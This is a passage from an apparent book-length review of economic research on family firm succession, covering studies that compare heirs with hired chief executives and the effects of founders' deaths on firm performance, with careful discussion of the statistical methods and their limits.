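Pérez-González's *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* follows listed American companies through 335 changes of chief executive between 1980 and 2001. Each company dated from before 1971 and had a large shareholder, a founder still involved, or several relatives among its directors, officers and shareholders. In 122 cases, the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the previous one, to a founder or to a large shareholder. In the other 213, the new chief executive was unrelated to any of them.

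Before the succession, companies that chose an heir were about as profitable as those that chose a hired successor, with operating returns on assets of 14.1% and 13.9%. Heirs were 43 on average when they took over, eight years younger than hired successors, which suggests that relatives were held to a lower standard.

Investors reacted more favourably to hired successors. Share prices rose by an average of 1.7% around the announcement of a hired successor and fell by 0.2% when the successor was an heir, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Most of the difference came from 40 successors recruited from other companies, whose appointments raised share prices by 4.8%. A statistical test less sensitive to extreme cases showed no reliable difference between heirs and hired successors.

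Share prices respond only to news, so they are a poor guide here. If investors have known for years that the founder's daughter will take over, the price already reflects what they think of her. The announcement may then have no effect, even if they expect her to do badly.

Profits are more informative. Pérez-González compared average operating return on assets in the three years after each succession with the average in the three years before. The table shows the change in percentage points, first unadjusted and then relative to two sets of comparison companies. The last two columns divide the heirs by the college they attended.

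| Change in operating return on assets | Hired successors | All heirs | Heirs from selective colleges | Other heirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | +0.21 | −1.88 | +0.05 | −4.31 |
| Relative to the industry | +1.00 | −1.14 | +0.73 | −3.49 |
| Relative to companies that had been similarly profitable for their industry | +1.46 | −0.59 | +1.00 | −2.59 |

Heirs did about 2 points worse than hired successors in every row, a gap equal to roughly 15% of what the companies had earned before. The gap was 2.7 points after Pérez-González controlled for size, ownership and other characteristics.

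But the source of the gap changes from row to row. Without adjustment, profits fell under heirs and hardly changed under hired successors. When the companies are compared with similarly profitable ones, the fall under heirs is about two-thirds smaller and too small to distinguish from zero, while profits clearly improve under hired successors. Much of the drop under heirs would apparently have happened anyway, because the companies' industries were becoming less profitable or their own good years were ending. Choosing an heir hurt companies mainly because they missed the improvement a hired successor would have brought.

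Market values followed the same pattern. Compared with similar companies, the ratio of market value to assets barely changed under heirs but rose by 0.25, from about 1.5, under hired successors.

This is hard to explain by heirs investing more for the long term. Their companies already spent less on research before the succession, 2.9% of assets compared with 4.6%, and they didn't catch up afterwards. Research is only one kind of long-term investment, but there is no sign in the market values that investors saw other kinds.

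Pérez-González also tested whether hired successors raise profits by breaking promises to employees, an explanation close to the French one. He found no sign that they cut jobs or sold off property and equipment more than heirs did.

The loss of the departing chief executive's knowledge doesn't seem to explain much either. In 236 of the 335 cases he stayed on as chairman and could still advise his successor. Profits did not change noticeably more or less in those cases than in the others.

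### Heirs from selective colleges

The heirs who had attended selective colleges did about as well as hired successors. Pérez-González classed a college as selective if it was among the 189 ranked highest in a 1980 guide to American colleges. This standard was fairly low, since some of the 189 mainly considered applicants from the top half of their high school class. Of the 122 heirs, 68 had attended one of these colleges. The other 54 include heirs whose college was foreign or unknown.

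Profits fell at 40 of the 54 companies whose heirs had attended obscure colleges, and the average decline was 4.31 points, more than a quarter of what the companies had earned before. Their costs rose, and their sales grew more slowly than those of other heirs' companies. Companies that hired successors from similar colleges showed no such decline, so the education itself was probably not the problem. Unlike the heirs, those hired managers had to prove themselves in other ways before getting the top job.

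Families were more likely to appoint an heir from a less selective college when the company had been doing unusually well. Some of the later decline was therefore regression to the mean, which is why comparing these companies with similarly profitable ones reduces the decline from 4.31 points to a still large 2.59.

The heirs from selective colleges did not fall behind, which suggests that heirs don't all lack something hired managers have, such as the drive of someone who started with nothing. The damage seems to come from the weaker heirs, whether they lacked ability or effort, although the groups are small.

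Pérez-González's results for later generations seem to contradict the recovery that Villalonga and Amit found. Among heirs, the change in profits was 2.2 points worse when the new chief executive belonged to the third or a later generation than when he belonged to the second. Both results could be true, because Villalonga and Amit measured how much companies were worth while a grandchild was in charge, and Pérez-González measured how profits changed when the grandchild took over. A company's profits could fall at that point and it could still be worth as much as a typical non-family company. Either estimate could also be due to chance.

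### When companies return to family leadership

A family can also take the top job back after a period under a hired manager. Barroso, Kowalewski and Luitel (2026) studied more than 1,600 appointments of chief executives around the world and found that share prices did not fall on average when a company returned to family leadership. Profits rose afterwards, but valuations fell.

Profits can rise while a company's valuation falls for several reasons. A new chief executive might raise profits quickly by cutting spending that would have paid off later, leading investors to lower their valuation of the company. Investors might also worry that the family will take more of the profits for itself. The family may not have caused the rise in profits if, like the Fords, it returned to running the company when profits were unusually low and likely to recover anyway.

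### Why the choice of successor still gets in the way

Before-and-after comparisons can still mislead when the reason for choosing an heir also affects later profits. For example, a founder may appoint his son because good outside candidates learned that the company's biggest customer was about to leave and turned the job down. Profits then fall, and the son appears to have caused a decline that would have happened under any successor. Matching companies on past profits doesn't help, because those profits don't reflect the coming loss of the customer.

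Founders' choices can also bias the comparison in favor of heirs. A founder with a talented daughter may hand over to her as soon as she is ready, while one with an unpromising son may hire a manager instead. The heirs in the data would then be more capable than the typical founder's child, and the results would understate the damage from handing companies to children regardless of merit.

Pérez-González's sample also leaves out companies that failed before 1994, because he began with companies that were on the stock market that year and searched for their successions back to 1980. For example, a company that an heir took over in 1982 and that went bankrupt in 1990 would be missing. Companies ruined by hired successors are missing too, so the effect on the gap between heirs and hired successors depends on which group failed more often.

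His 2-point gap is therefore an uncertain estimate of what companies lost by choosing a relative. Bennedsen and colleagues' Danish study avoids much of this problem by using the sex of a first child, which founders cannot choose based on the profits they expect.

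## Natural experiments on family succession

Danish chief executives are more likely to hand over to a relative when their first child is a boy. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore compared how profits changed at the handover depending on whether the departing chief executive's first child was a boy or a girl.

The study covers 5,334 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2002 at Danish limited liability companies, most of them private and many small. An heir took over in a third of the cases. About half of these heirs were children of the departing chief executive, and the rest were spouses, siblings and other relatives.

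Among the 4,692 departing chief executives who had children, 39.0% of those whose first child was a boy handed over to a relative, compared with 29.4% of those whose first child was a girl. The whole difference came from sons and daughters, who took over in 23.5% of cases when the first child was a boy and 12.7% when the first child was a girl. Other relatives were about equally likely to take over in both groups.

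Both groups of firms change chief executives, so this study and the others that use the sex of children compare heirs with hired successors, not with founders.

In Bennedsen and colleagues' simple averages, the industry-adjusted return on assets of Danish firms fell by 0.1 percentage points under heirs and rose by 1.3 points under hired successors. Most of this gap came from the improvement under hired successors, as in Pérez-González's American data.

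### How a one-point gap becomes a nine-point loss

After the succession, family firms where the first-born child was a son fell behind those where it was a daughter by about 1.2 percentage points of return on assets. The figure is relative to the industry and compares the three years after the succession with the three years before.

Having a first-born son rather than a daughter changed the choice at only about 9.6% of these firms. If the whole gap comes from those firms, their average loss must be 1.2 ÷ 0.096, or roughly 12.6 points using unrounded figures. The table shows the same calculation with different adjustments for the firm's size, age and earlier profits, and the year of the succession.

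| Change in return on assets | Raw gap between the two groups (points) | Rise in the chance of an heir (points) | Implied effect of choosing an heir (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to the industry | −1.20 | 9.6 | −12.6 | −21.0 to −4.2 |
| Relative to the industry, with controls | −0.86 | 9.3 | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.6 |
| Relative to similarly profitable firms, with controls | −0.83 | 9.4 | −8.9 | −16.4 to −1.3 |

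Dividing by such a small number multiplies both the raw gap and any error in it by more than ten. If chance widens the gap by a tenth of a point, the estimated loss grows by more than a point. This is why the intervals are wide even with thousands of successions.

The central estimates are also hard to take literally. The average firm in the study earned 6.5% on its assets, so a loss of 9 percentage points would exceed its entire return. In their abstract, Bennedsen and colleagues claim only a loss of "at least four percentage points".

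A loss of 4 points would matter a great deal, but it would produce a raw gap of only about 0.4 points, and the margin of error on the gap is about 0.7 points either way. If the true loss were 4 points, a study of this size would find a statistically significant loss less than one time in five, and when it did, its estimate would be nearly double the true loss or more. The evidence that heirs did worse is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they did worse by 9 points.

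### The firms whose choice depended on a son

Of every 100 firms, about 29 would have appointed an heir even if the first child had been a girl. Another 61 would have chosen a hired successor even if the first child had been a boy. The remaining 10 appointed an heir only because they had a first-born son, and the estimate applies to those 10. (The calculation assumes that no family did the reverse, choosing an heir after a first-born girl but an outsider after a first-born boy.)

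Those heirs may not be typical, because the 10 are families in which a boy's place in the birth order tipped the decision. They exclude families that would have handed over to a daughter just as readily, and families whose son was so capable that he would have got the job even with an older sister. This makes the 10 a good place to look for the damage done by ignoring merit.

Bennedsen and colleagues concluded that heirs at firms whose choice of successor depended on the child's sex were not unusual, at least in their measured qualifications. But the estimates leave plenty of room for doubt. Across all successions, heirs were 17 percentage points less likely than hired successors to have attended college and 13 points less likely to have been chief executive of another company. At the firms whose choice depended on the child's sex, the estimated differences were 31 and 24 points. The two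 sets of figures are too imprecise to tell apart statistically, but they are consistent with weaker heirs at those firms.

### Checks on the Danish result

Before the hand-off, the two groups of firms looked alike. Return on assets was 6.6% where the departing chief executive's first child was a boy and 6.9% where it was a girl, and the firms were about the same size and age. The chief executives in both groups had 2.2 children on average and the same divorce rate.

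Profits at the firms with heirs and the other firms were not already diverging before the succession. The firms with heirs also did not recover afterwards, although they should have if the heirs were still learning or waiting for investments to pay off. But the estimates for the later years are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable recovery.

Parents with sons may retire at a different time from parents with daughters, perhaps waiting until a son is ready. Bennedsen and colleagues therefore tried a second instrument, whether the departing chief executive died in the year of the succession. With it, they estimated the loss from choosing an heir at 3.7 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 6.5. This is the most precise of their estimates and the most plausible in size, but a death can also hurt a firm directly, whoever takes over.

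In principle, the cleanest test combines the two ideas by using the first child's sex only among firms whose chief executive died. Only 447 such firms had the necessary data. The estimated loss was about 15 points, with a margin of error of nearly 28 points either way, which is too imprecise to show whether family succession hurt or helped performance.

The estimated loss also appeared in firms where heirs should find it harder to move profits to their families. It was 11.4 points among the larger half of firms and 9.3 points among firms with a formal board of directors. This is evidence against the possibility that heirs earned just as much as hired successors but diverted the money. The loss was also about 9 points where a relative of the departing chief executive stayed on the board, so it is unlikely that hired successors looked better only because they arrived with a takeover by a more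 efficient company.

The Danish data give little support to the idea that heirs' firms earned lower profits because they were safer or invested more for the long term. Heirs' firms were no less likely to go bankrupt or into liquidation within three years. Among the less profitable half of firms, choosing an heir was estimated to raise the chance of failure by 17 percentage points, although this estimate is only borderline significant. Firms' assets also grew no faster under heirs, though they would have if heirs had been investing more for the long term.

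The estimated losses were largest in industries where good management would be expected to matter most. They were 12 points in fast-growing industries, 14 points in high-wage industries and 16 points in industries with highly educated workers. In industries where family successions were common, the estimate was 5 points and indistinguishable from zero. This pattern is only suggestive evidence that heirs lacked managerial skill, because each estimate has a margin of error of 8 points or more, and chance could easily produce differences of this size between industries.

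### Other ways a son could affect the firm

Dividing by 0.096 would also inflate any effect that a first-born son has on profits apart from the choice of successor. If having a first-born son lowered later profits by 0.3 points for a reason unrelated to succession, the estimated loss from choosing an heir would be about 3 points too large.

Heirs may look worse than hired managers partly because of what their fathers did before leaving. Kodama, Murakami and Tanaka (2021), in *No successor, no success?*, used the sex of the first child to study small businesses in Japan and found that having a potential successor in the family raised profits while the parent was still in charge. Managers who expected a child to take over improved efficiency, found better suppliers and invested in information technology. A son may therefore inherit a firm with little left to improve, while a hired manager who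 replaces a father without a successor still has obvious improvements to make. The son would then look worse even if the two were equally able.

Before the succession, Danish firms with a first-born son had slightly lower profits than other firms. But the margin of error on that difference is about 0.8 points, so their profits could have been as much as half a point higher. If they had such an advantage and lost it at the succession for reasons unrelated to the heir, that loss would explain about half of the raw gap.

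Finnish families also start preparing long before the succession. Domnisoru and Miller (2025), in *Planning for Family Succession*, found that entrepreneurs whose first child was a girl went on to have up to 2.5% more children, and that sons got far more experience of the family business. At family-owned firms in male-dominated industries, about 42% of sons had worked at their father's firm before he left, and their sisters were 24 percentage points less likely to have. A son's work may affect the firm even if he never runs it. Larger families give the firm more candidates, which could also change who takes over and how good they are.

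Family size in Denmark was the same whether the first-born was a boy or a girl, so it doesn't seem to be a problem there. The difference in preparation is harder to dismiss. It probably makes sons better heirs than they would otherwise be. If so, the Danish study understates the damage from appointing an unprepared heir.

Domnisoru and Miller also applied the Danish method to 18,945 Finnish successions. A first-born daughter reduced the chance of a family succession by only 5.3 percentage points, so the calculation multiplied any error by almost 19, and the result was far too imprecise to confirm or contradict the loss found in Denmark. They report that an earlier Swedish study by Bach also got imprecise results with this method and found no harm from family successors in ordinary comparisons.

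In the ordinary Finnish comparison, children of the departing chief executive did about as well as hired successors, and the weak results came from other relatives, such as spouses and siblings. This is in tension with the Danish estimate, which reflects only successions by children, because the sex of the first child did not affect how often other relatives took over. However, Finnish children usually took over when a parent retired or died, while other relatives took over from chief executives who were 45 on average, often in different circumstances. The Finnish comparison also has the usual problems with how families choose successors, so it is a reason for caution about the Danish result but does not refute it.

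### Why the estimate exceeds the ordinary one

An ordinary comparison of Danish heirs and hired successors, with similar controls, shows a loss of about 0.8 points under heirs, less than a tenth of the instrumental estimate. Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that families appoint heirs when they expect the firm to improve, or hire outsiders when they expect trouble. The ordinary comparison would then make heirs look better than they are.

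This probably happens, but the effect would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference. If heirs generally reduce firms' profitability by 9 points, the firms that chose them must have been heading for profits about 8 points higher than the firms that hired outsiders, after accounting for size, age and past profits. Few families could have foreseen a gap that large at a company that earns 6.5% on its assets.

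The instrument also captures only the loss at the roughly one in ten firms where a boy's birth decided whether an heir took over. Those heirs could do serious damage even if the average heir does little. This explanation fits the smaller losses in industries where family succession is common. Having a son could also affect a firm in ways unrelated to succession, as found in Japan, and this could add to the estimated loss.

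Chance may explain some of the remaining gap between the two estimates, since the confidence interval includes losses as small as 1.3 points, not far from the ordinary estimate. But a similar gap appears in research on whom firms recruit after a succession. Tsoutsoura (2025) reports that the average IQ of new employees fell by about 1 point after a family succession in an ordinary before-and-after comparison, and by 4 to 5 points when the first child's sex served as the instrument. This second gap makes chance a less convincing explanation, although any side effect of having a son could distort the instrumental estimates in both studies.

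It seems most likely that the swayed firms did lose a few points, and that chance and perhaps side effects inflated the estimated loss. The estimate from deaths is also a few points, though it has its own problems.

An heir's family tie to the old chief executive need not hurt performance. Japanese business families sometimes adopt a capable adult as heir, and Mehrotra and co-authors, using instruments based on family structure, found that adopted heirs improved performance. Adoption lets a family choose from a much larger pool, so this finding supports the idea that Danish families lost money by choosing only among their sons.

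### Management in emerging economies

Profit data show that firms did worse under heirs, but not what the heirs did differently. *All in the family?* (Lemos and Scur, 2016) studied how manufacturing firms, most of them in Latin America, were managed. It combined a new survey of firms' ownership histories and founders' children with the World Management Survey, in which interviewers ask about 18 management topics and score each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The final sample was 810 firms in 12 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Turkey and Italy.

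According to a later article by Scur summarising the research, either a second-generation heir or a hired successor had replaced the founder as chief executive at all these firms. The research therefore compares the two kinds of successor with each other, rather than comparing either with founders.

The first child's sex had less influence on succession in these countries than whether the founder had any sons. Among founders with the same number of children, those with at least one son were about 30 percentage points more likely to keep the job in the family. (George uses the sons of Indian politicians in a similar way.) The 30-point difference is much larger than the one in Denmark, so the calculation multiplies errors by about three instead of ten. A weakness of this comparison is that some parents keep having children until they get a boy, so a founder who stopped after three daughters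 may have different attitudes from one who stopped when his third child was a son.

Lemos and Scur estimated that choosing an heir as chief executive lowered a firm's management score by 0.81 standard deviations, enough to move an average firm to about the 21st percentile. The gap in an ordinary comparison was 0.37 standard deviations. Family-owned firms with a hired chief executive were as well managed as firms without a controlling family, so the lower scores apparently resulted from family management rather than family ownership.

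In Brazilian family firms, a management score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% more sales per employee. Scur estimates that choosing an heir likely lowers productivity by 5% to 10%. This estimate is less certain than the one for management, because well-managed firms may be more productive for other reasons.

Lemos and Scur think lack of skill only partly explains the low scores. As Sraer and Thesmar did for France, they argue that family firms have an unwritten understanding with their workers, who accept lower pay in return for job security. In their model, good management is partly a way of finding out who works well, and this information is worth collecting only if the chief executive will act on it. An heir who sacks a weak worker damages the family's reputation for keeping its word, so he has less reason to collect the information. A hired successor made no such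 promise and has less to lose by sacking someone.

Scur reports that the data support the model's predictions. If the model is right, even a talented heir might choose to manage loosely, and some of what the firm loses in productivity would go to its workers as job security. Lower wages could then protect profits, as they seem to have done in France. They evidently did not do so at the Danish firms, so this arrangement can't be the whole explanation there.

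### Patents after a family succession

Job security may help innovation, because innovation requires people to try things that often fail. In *CEO Succession and Patenting in Family Firms*, Amore, Bennedsen and colleagues (2025) reused the Danish data and the same instrument, and found that choosing an heir increased the number of patents a firm filed. Other patents also cited the firm's patents more often, which is a common sign of quality.

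*CEO Succession and Innovation in Family Firms*, a working version of the research, covers 6,238 successions between 1990 and 2013 and estimates the increase at about 6%. In the ordinary comparison, family firms patented slightly less than other firms. Patenting before the succession was the same whether the first child was a boy or a girl, which is evidence against the idea that fathers with sons had already become more innovative.

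Most Danish firms never file a patent, so the researchers added 1 to every firm's count before calculating the 6% increase. For a firm that starts with no patents, the estimated increase amounts to one extra patent about every 16 years. This is tiny in absolute terms, but it is more than three times the average level before the successions when both are measured on the researchers' scale. As with profits, the instrument may overstate a real effect.

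The increase in patents also may not mean that firms invented more. It appeared in the first year after the hand-off, which is very little time for new research to produce results. The researchers accept that heirs may partly be patenting knowledge the firm already had, perhaps because they care more about keeping it in the family.

Heirs with engineering degrees accounted for most of the increase. Amore and colleagues also found that fewer employees lost their jobs under heirs, and suggest that this made people more willing to experiment. The same job security that gives an heir little reason to monitor his workers could therefore help the firm's engineers. But heirs were not randomly assigned to study engineering, and families may encourage it when the firm already depends on new technology.

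These results are consistent with the fall in profits. A firm can spend more on research and earn less for several years, and only a small minority of the Danish firms patented anything, so gains among them would hardly change the average. Heirs' patience could make up for their low profits only if the patents eventually earned back several percentage points of return on assets, and most of these firms had no patents.

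## Deaths of founders and chief executives

Unexpected deaths are the closest researchers can get to removing founders at random. The timing of a fatal car crash, for example, has nothing to do with the company's prospects, whereas founders who retire choose their moment and boards that dismiss a founder are usually reacting to trouble. Unexpected deaths also show what a company loses along with its founder, which the studies of first-born sons can't.

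The fall in a firm's performance after a founder's death still combines several effects. Suppose a founder earned 12% a year on her firm's assets, and after she dies the firm earns 7% in the first year and 9% from the third year on. Of the five points lost at first, two were due to the upheaval and were temporary. The other three lasted, but they may not all be due to the loss of her ability. If the firm could have found someone able to earn 10% by searching for a year, it lost two points because she was better than anyone available and one because it had to choose in a hurry.

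Researchers can separate the temporary loss from the lasting one by following firms for long enough. It is much harder to tell whether a loss reflects an exceptional founder or a poor replacement. A sudden death probably does more damage than a planned retirement.

### Start-ups that lose a founder

Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found large, lasting falls in growth and profitability. The main effect was closure at small start-ups and lower growth at larger ones, where sales fell by about 60% on average. The entrepreneurs came from a tax database of 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and each had owned at least 10% of a firm when it was founded, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Even firms more than eight years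 old suffered a large, lasting drop in sales.

An earlier version of the study, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015), gives more detail on a smaller group of 205 founders who had owned more than half of their firms. Becker and Hvide paired each firm with a similar one, started in the same year, whose founder lived. The two groups performed alike until the deaths. Afterwards, the firms that had lost their founders were about 16 percentage points less likely to be in business, and they showed no sign of catching up within five years. About 20% of them went bankrupt, compared with 10% of the others, so not all of the closures were families choosing to wind up a business they didn't want.

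Regression to the mean can't easily explain this gap. If the founders' early success was partly luck, the luck should have run out just as fast at the paired firms.

The upheaval of changing leaders is a more serious rival explanation. If it were the main cause, a young firm should suffer about as much from the death of any chief executive. Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of 142 chief executives who were founders with the deaths of 114 who were not. The founders' deaths reduced firms' survival by much more, although in this early sample a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The difference also appeared in the published study, and Becker and Hvide attributed it to the loss of the entrepreneur's own contribution.

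The founders who were chief executives also owned at least half of their firms, which weakens the test. Their deaths took away the firm's manager and its controlling owner on the same day, whereas after a hired chief executive dies, the owner can still reassure the bank and pick a replacement. Losing the owner alone doesn't seem to explain the damage, since it came mostly from the deaths of founders who had worked at the firm. But losing both at once could do more harm than the two losses would separately, even added together.

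The deaths of 346 minority owners did little or no harm, which suggests that grief in a close-knit group was not the main problem either. (This is hard to square with the published study, which counted people with as little as 10% as entrepreneurs and still found large effects.)

Incompetent heirs are also an unlikely explanation. Four years after the death, the founder's family still owned more than half of the typical surviving firm. Surviving firms did about equally well whether or not the family had sold. Firms that a relative had co-owned from the start seemed to cope better than others with the founder's death, though there were few such firms.

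American start-ups also did worse after a founder died, but the effect was smaller. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used census and tax records to find about 25,000 start-ups where a member of the original team had died at 60 or younger, and matched each with a similar start-up that had no such death. Losing a founder cut employment by about 25% and revenue by about 29% over the next five years. Much of the decline came from firms that closed within a year. Employment at the surviving firms fell by only about 7%.

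The American losses may look smaller partly because of how founders were identified. The records don't show who owned a corporation, so Choi and colleagues counted as founders the three best-paid people among those present from the first day. Some of these were probably senior employees who hadn't founded the company.

The sudden loss of a founder can badly hurt a firm even when the founder is the wrong person to keep running it. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, studied American start-ups backed by venture capital, where investors often replace the founder. They used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements as an instrument, because these laws affect how many outside executives are free to take the job. Start-ups that replaced their founders did worse in a plain comparison, but replacement improved performance when its effect was estimated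 with the instrument. These investors could choose when to replace a founder and look for someone better, which a firm whose founder has just died cannot do.

### Deaths at listed companies

At large companies, the average effect of a chief executive's death is close to zero. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) covers 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. About 40% of those who died were founders. The study relies mainly on 152 deaths classed as sudden, meaning that no report of ill health came first, because when a chief executive has been ill for months, investors have already guessed at a succession and the illness itself may have harmed the company.

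Over the four days around a sudden death, share prices fell by an average of 1.0% after allowing for the wider market, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The average was small because large losses and gains cancelled out. A tenth of the companies lost at least 13% of their value and another tenth gained at least 11%, a spread about twice as wide as usual.

| Who died suddenly, or where | Average change in share price over four days |
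|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.38% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.39% |
| Founders under 59 | −5.92% |
| Founders over 65 | +7.04% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Companies listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Companies listed for longer | +0.7% |

Investors seem to have anticipated how the companies would perform. Over the next two years, return on assets fell at the companies whose shares had dropped most and rose at those whose shares had gained most. After adjusting for similar companies, the first group was also 14 percentage points more likely to fail within three years, although this estimate is only borderline significant. Across all sudden deaths, return on assets changed by just 0.1 points on average.

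Changes in pay explain little of this. Jenter and colleagues had usable figures for only 48 cases, but in those the average difference between the old and new chief executive's annual pay was about 0.05% of the company's market value.

### Founders who stay too long

A 7% rise in the share price when an old founder dies suggests that investors thought the company would be better off without him. His age could explain a small fall, because he would have left soon anyway, but not a gain. If investors had expected him to stay for another five years, a 7% gain would mean they thought each of those years would cost the company about 1.4% of its value.

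Old chief executives seem to be a problem mainly when they have also held the job for a long time. Jenter and colleagues split chief executives at the median age of 62 and the median tenure of 14 years. Share prices rose by 3.7% after the deaths of those who were both older and long-serving, but hardly moved after the deaths of older ones with shorter tenures. Jenter and colleagues' explanation is that many old chief executives reduce a company's value, and that boards can remove the newer ones but not founders or people who have been in charge for decades. The same protection from dismissal might make heirs careless.

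The founder figures come from very few deaths. If founders made up 40% of sudden deaths, as they did of the whole sample, about 60 founders died suddenly, and each of the two averages covers perhaps 20 of them. The reactions varied so much that an average over 20 deaths would have a margin of error of around 4 points either way. The contrast between young and old founders is too large for that error to explain, but the exact figures are not reliable. When founders are also split by tenure, only four were old and had served for a short time.

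Share prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to management. A founder often owns a large block of shares, and his death may break it up and make a profitable takeover more likely. *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2009) studies founders' deaths at large companies. A 2005 draft cites earlier research in which share prices rose more when the dead executive had owned a larger stake, whether or not he was a founder. Profits would be a better guide here. They improved after the deaths of old and long-serving chief executives, but not by enough to rule out chance.

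### Founders who leave after good years

Adams and colleagues used two instruments for whether a founder was chief executive, rather than following companies before and after a founder died. The first was the share of a company's founders who were already dead, since a dead founder can't hold the job. The second was the number of founders, since a company with several is more likely to have one in charge. The sample was 321 large American companies between 1992 and 1999, and a founder ran 50 of them at some point.

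In an ordinary comparison, Tobin's q was 0.37 higher when a founder was chief executive, for a company with the average q of about 2. With the instruments, the estimated advantage was 3, which is too large to believe. When a different statistical method was used with the same instruments, the estimate was 0.78. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size. Even the direction depends on the assumption that founders' deaths affect the company only by changing who runs it. That assumption could fail if, for example, a founder's death also left a controlling stake to children who quarrelled.

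The ordinary comparison between companies run by their founders and other companies may understate how much value founders add. Adams and colleagues argue that strong results make a founder less likely to stay as chief executive, so some excellent companies end up in the group without founders, which narrows the gap. When they tested this directly, they found that founders were more likely to step down after either unusually good or unusually bad operating results.

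Adams and colleagues suggest that founders may prefer to leave when the company is doing well, or may want to sell their shares while the price is high. A founder may also find it easier to install his child after several good years. The child then takes over near a peak in the company's performance, as Pérez-González found for heirs from less selective colleges.

These departures also help explain how founder-led companies can be highly valued while investors are relieved when old founders die. Founders who die in office at 70 are those who did not retire after a good year at 55, so they may not be typical of founders in general. Similarly, a founder's performance at 45, at the height of his success, is a poor guide to how he will manage at 75.

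### Why start-ups suffer more

Comparing averages overstates the conflict between the results for start-ups and listed companies. Among listed companies, the smallest and most recently listed, which are most like start-ups, lost the most value. Choi and colleagues also counted only deaths at age 60 or younger, while the chief executives in Jenter and colleagues' full sample were 62 on average. At listed companies, too, investors reacted badly to the deaths of young founders.

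Replacements are easier to find at a large company. The typical listed company named a permanent successor 15 days after a sudden death, and more than three-quarters of the successors already worked there. A start-up with six employees may have nobody who could take over. Jenter and colleagues also cite Italian research in which executives' deaths hurt firms only where the local labour market had few candidates.

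Private companies that are past the start-up stage seem to fall in between. In a Danish study that Becker and Hvide cite, return on assets fell by about 1 percentage point around the death of a chief executive, a real loss but much smaller than the collapse at many start-ups. It is unclear how quickly the danger fades with firm size. In the 2015 version of their study, Becker and Hvide found no reliable effect at firms with more than eight employees, but in the published version they found that sales fell by 60% at larger start-ups.

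### Lost knowledge or lost talent

A start-up may shrink after its founder dies because it has lost the founder's knowledge or because it has lost the founder's talent. The best evidence for knowledge comes from the deaths of employees who were not founders. Choi and colleagues found that the death of an employee who had joined in the first year cut employment and revenue by about 6%, and the start-ups had not fully recovered ten years later. When the employee had joined in the second year, the loss faded within a few years. People who joined a year apart seem unlikely to differ much in talent, although the first recruits may have been more committed or more able.

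Choi and colleagues attribute the lasting damage to "organization capital", a company's own routines, norms and tacit knowledge, which they think its first members carry with them. The losses were larger at start-ups in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where success depends more on relationships with particular customers. When a founder died, the fall in revenue was about 40% larger in these industries than in consumer industries. But losing a founder with more experience in the same industry did not do reliably more damage. If the damage comes from lost knowledge, it is probably knowledge of the particular company and its customers.

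Part of what a firm loses with its founder may be personal trust, which a successor can't learn. Medeiros Junior found that losing a founder cut a Brazilian start-up's credit by 63%, mainly when the founder had also been a manager. Lenders may have trusted the founder personally, but they may also have seen that the business was now weaker, and the fall in credit doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

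Two results fit the knowledge explanation less well. American start-ups aged six to eleven lost almost as much from a founder's death as younger ones, although the damage should shrink as a company matures if founders gradually teach others what they know. The companies also did not catch up, as they should have if successors learned on the job. Much of the loss may have been the founder's talent, which successors could not learn. Or successors may have learned the job too late, after rivals had taken the customers the start-ups needed to grow.

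## Tests of heirs' talent, effort and knowledge

In Norway, heirs who had spent years at the family firm did worse than heirs who came from other jobs. The opposite would be expected if successors struggled because they lacked the old chief executive's knowledge.

### Norwegian heirs from inside and outside the firm

Kustec and colleagues count an heir as an insider if he or she had worked at the firm, or sat on its board, for at least three years before taking over. By this definition, 74% of the heirs were insiders. At least 45% of the insiders had never held a full-time job anywhere else. Most of the sons who were outsiders had never worked full-time at the family firm.

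The table shows the change in operating return on assets from the five years before the hand-off to the five years after, in percentage points and relative to family firms whose successions came later.

| Heirs compared | Insiders | Outsiders | Number of insiders / outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heirs | −0.44 | +2.06 | 1,170 / 419 |
| Sons | −0.06 | +2.18 | 674 / 227 |
| First-born sons | −0.12 | +2.84 | 497 / 151 |
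| Heirs who took over because the chief executive had died | −3.17 | +1.26 | 89 / 47 |

Returns rose by 1.3 points under hired successors and by 0.2 points under heirs as a whole. Insider heirs account for the entire difference, since outsider heirs did at least as well as hired successors.

The 2.5-point gap between insiders and outsiders is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size depends on the method. It fell to 1.5 points when Kustec and colleagues used only firms with successions in 2016 as the comparison group. With that group, the gap between heirs in general and hired successors fell to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

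These results suggest that lost knowledge is not the main reason heirs do worse than hired successors. The inside sons had spent up to ten years learning how the firm worked, but returns did not improve under them. Outsiders and hired managers had the most to learn, yet returns rose under them compared with firms that kept their chief executive. The departing chief executive's knowledge may still have been valuable, but what the newcomers brought more than made up for its loss.

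Outsiders improved returns even after a death, when lost knowledge should do the most damage, while insiders did much worse than usual. With only 47 outsiders in this group, the gap is barely statistically significant, and it is even less certain when Kustec and colleagues measure profit after other costs and income.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the gap. Four years before the hand-off, the insiders' firms earned 12.2% on their assets and the outsiders' firms 10.2%, perhaps because children are more willing to join a business that is doing well. If half of that 2-point lead was luck, losing that half would account for 1 point of the 2.5-point gap. To test for this, Kustec and colleagues repeated the analysis as if each succession had happened three or four years earlier. They found no reliable gap, but should have found one if the insiders' firms had already been losing their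 lead.

### Experience or talent

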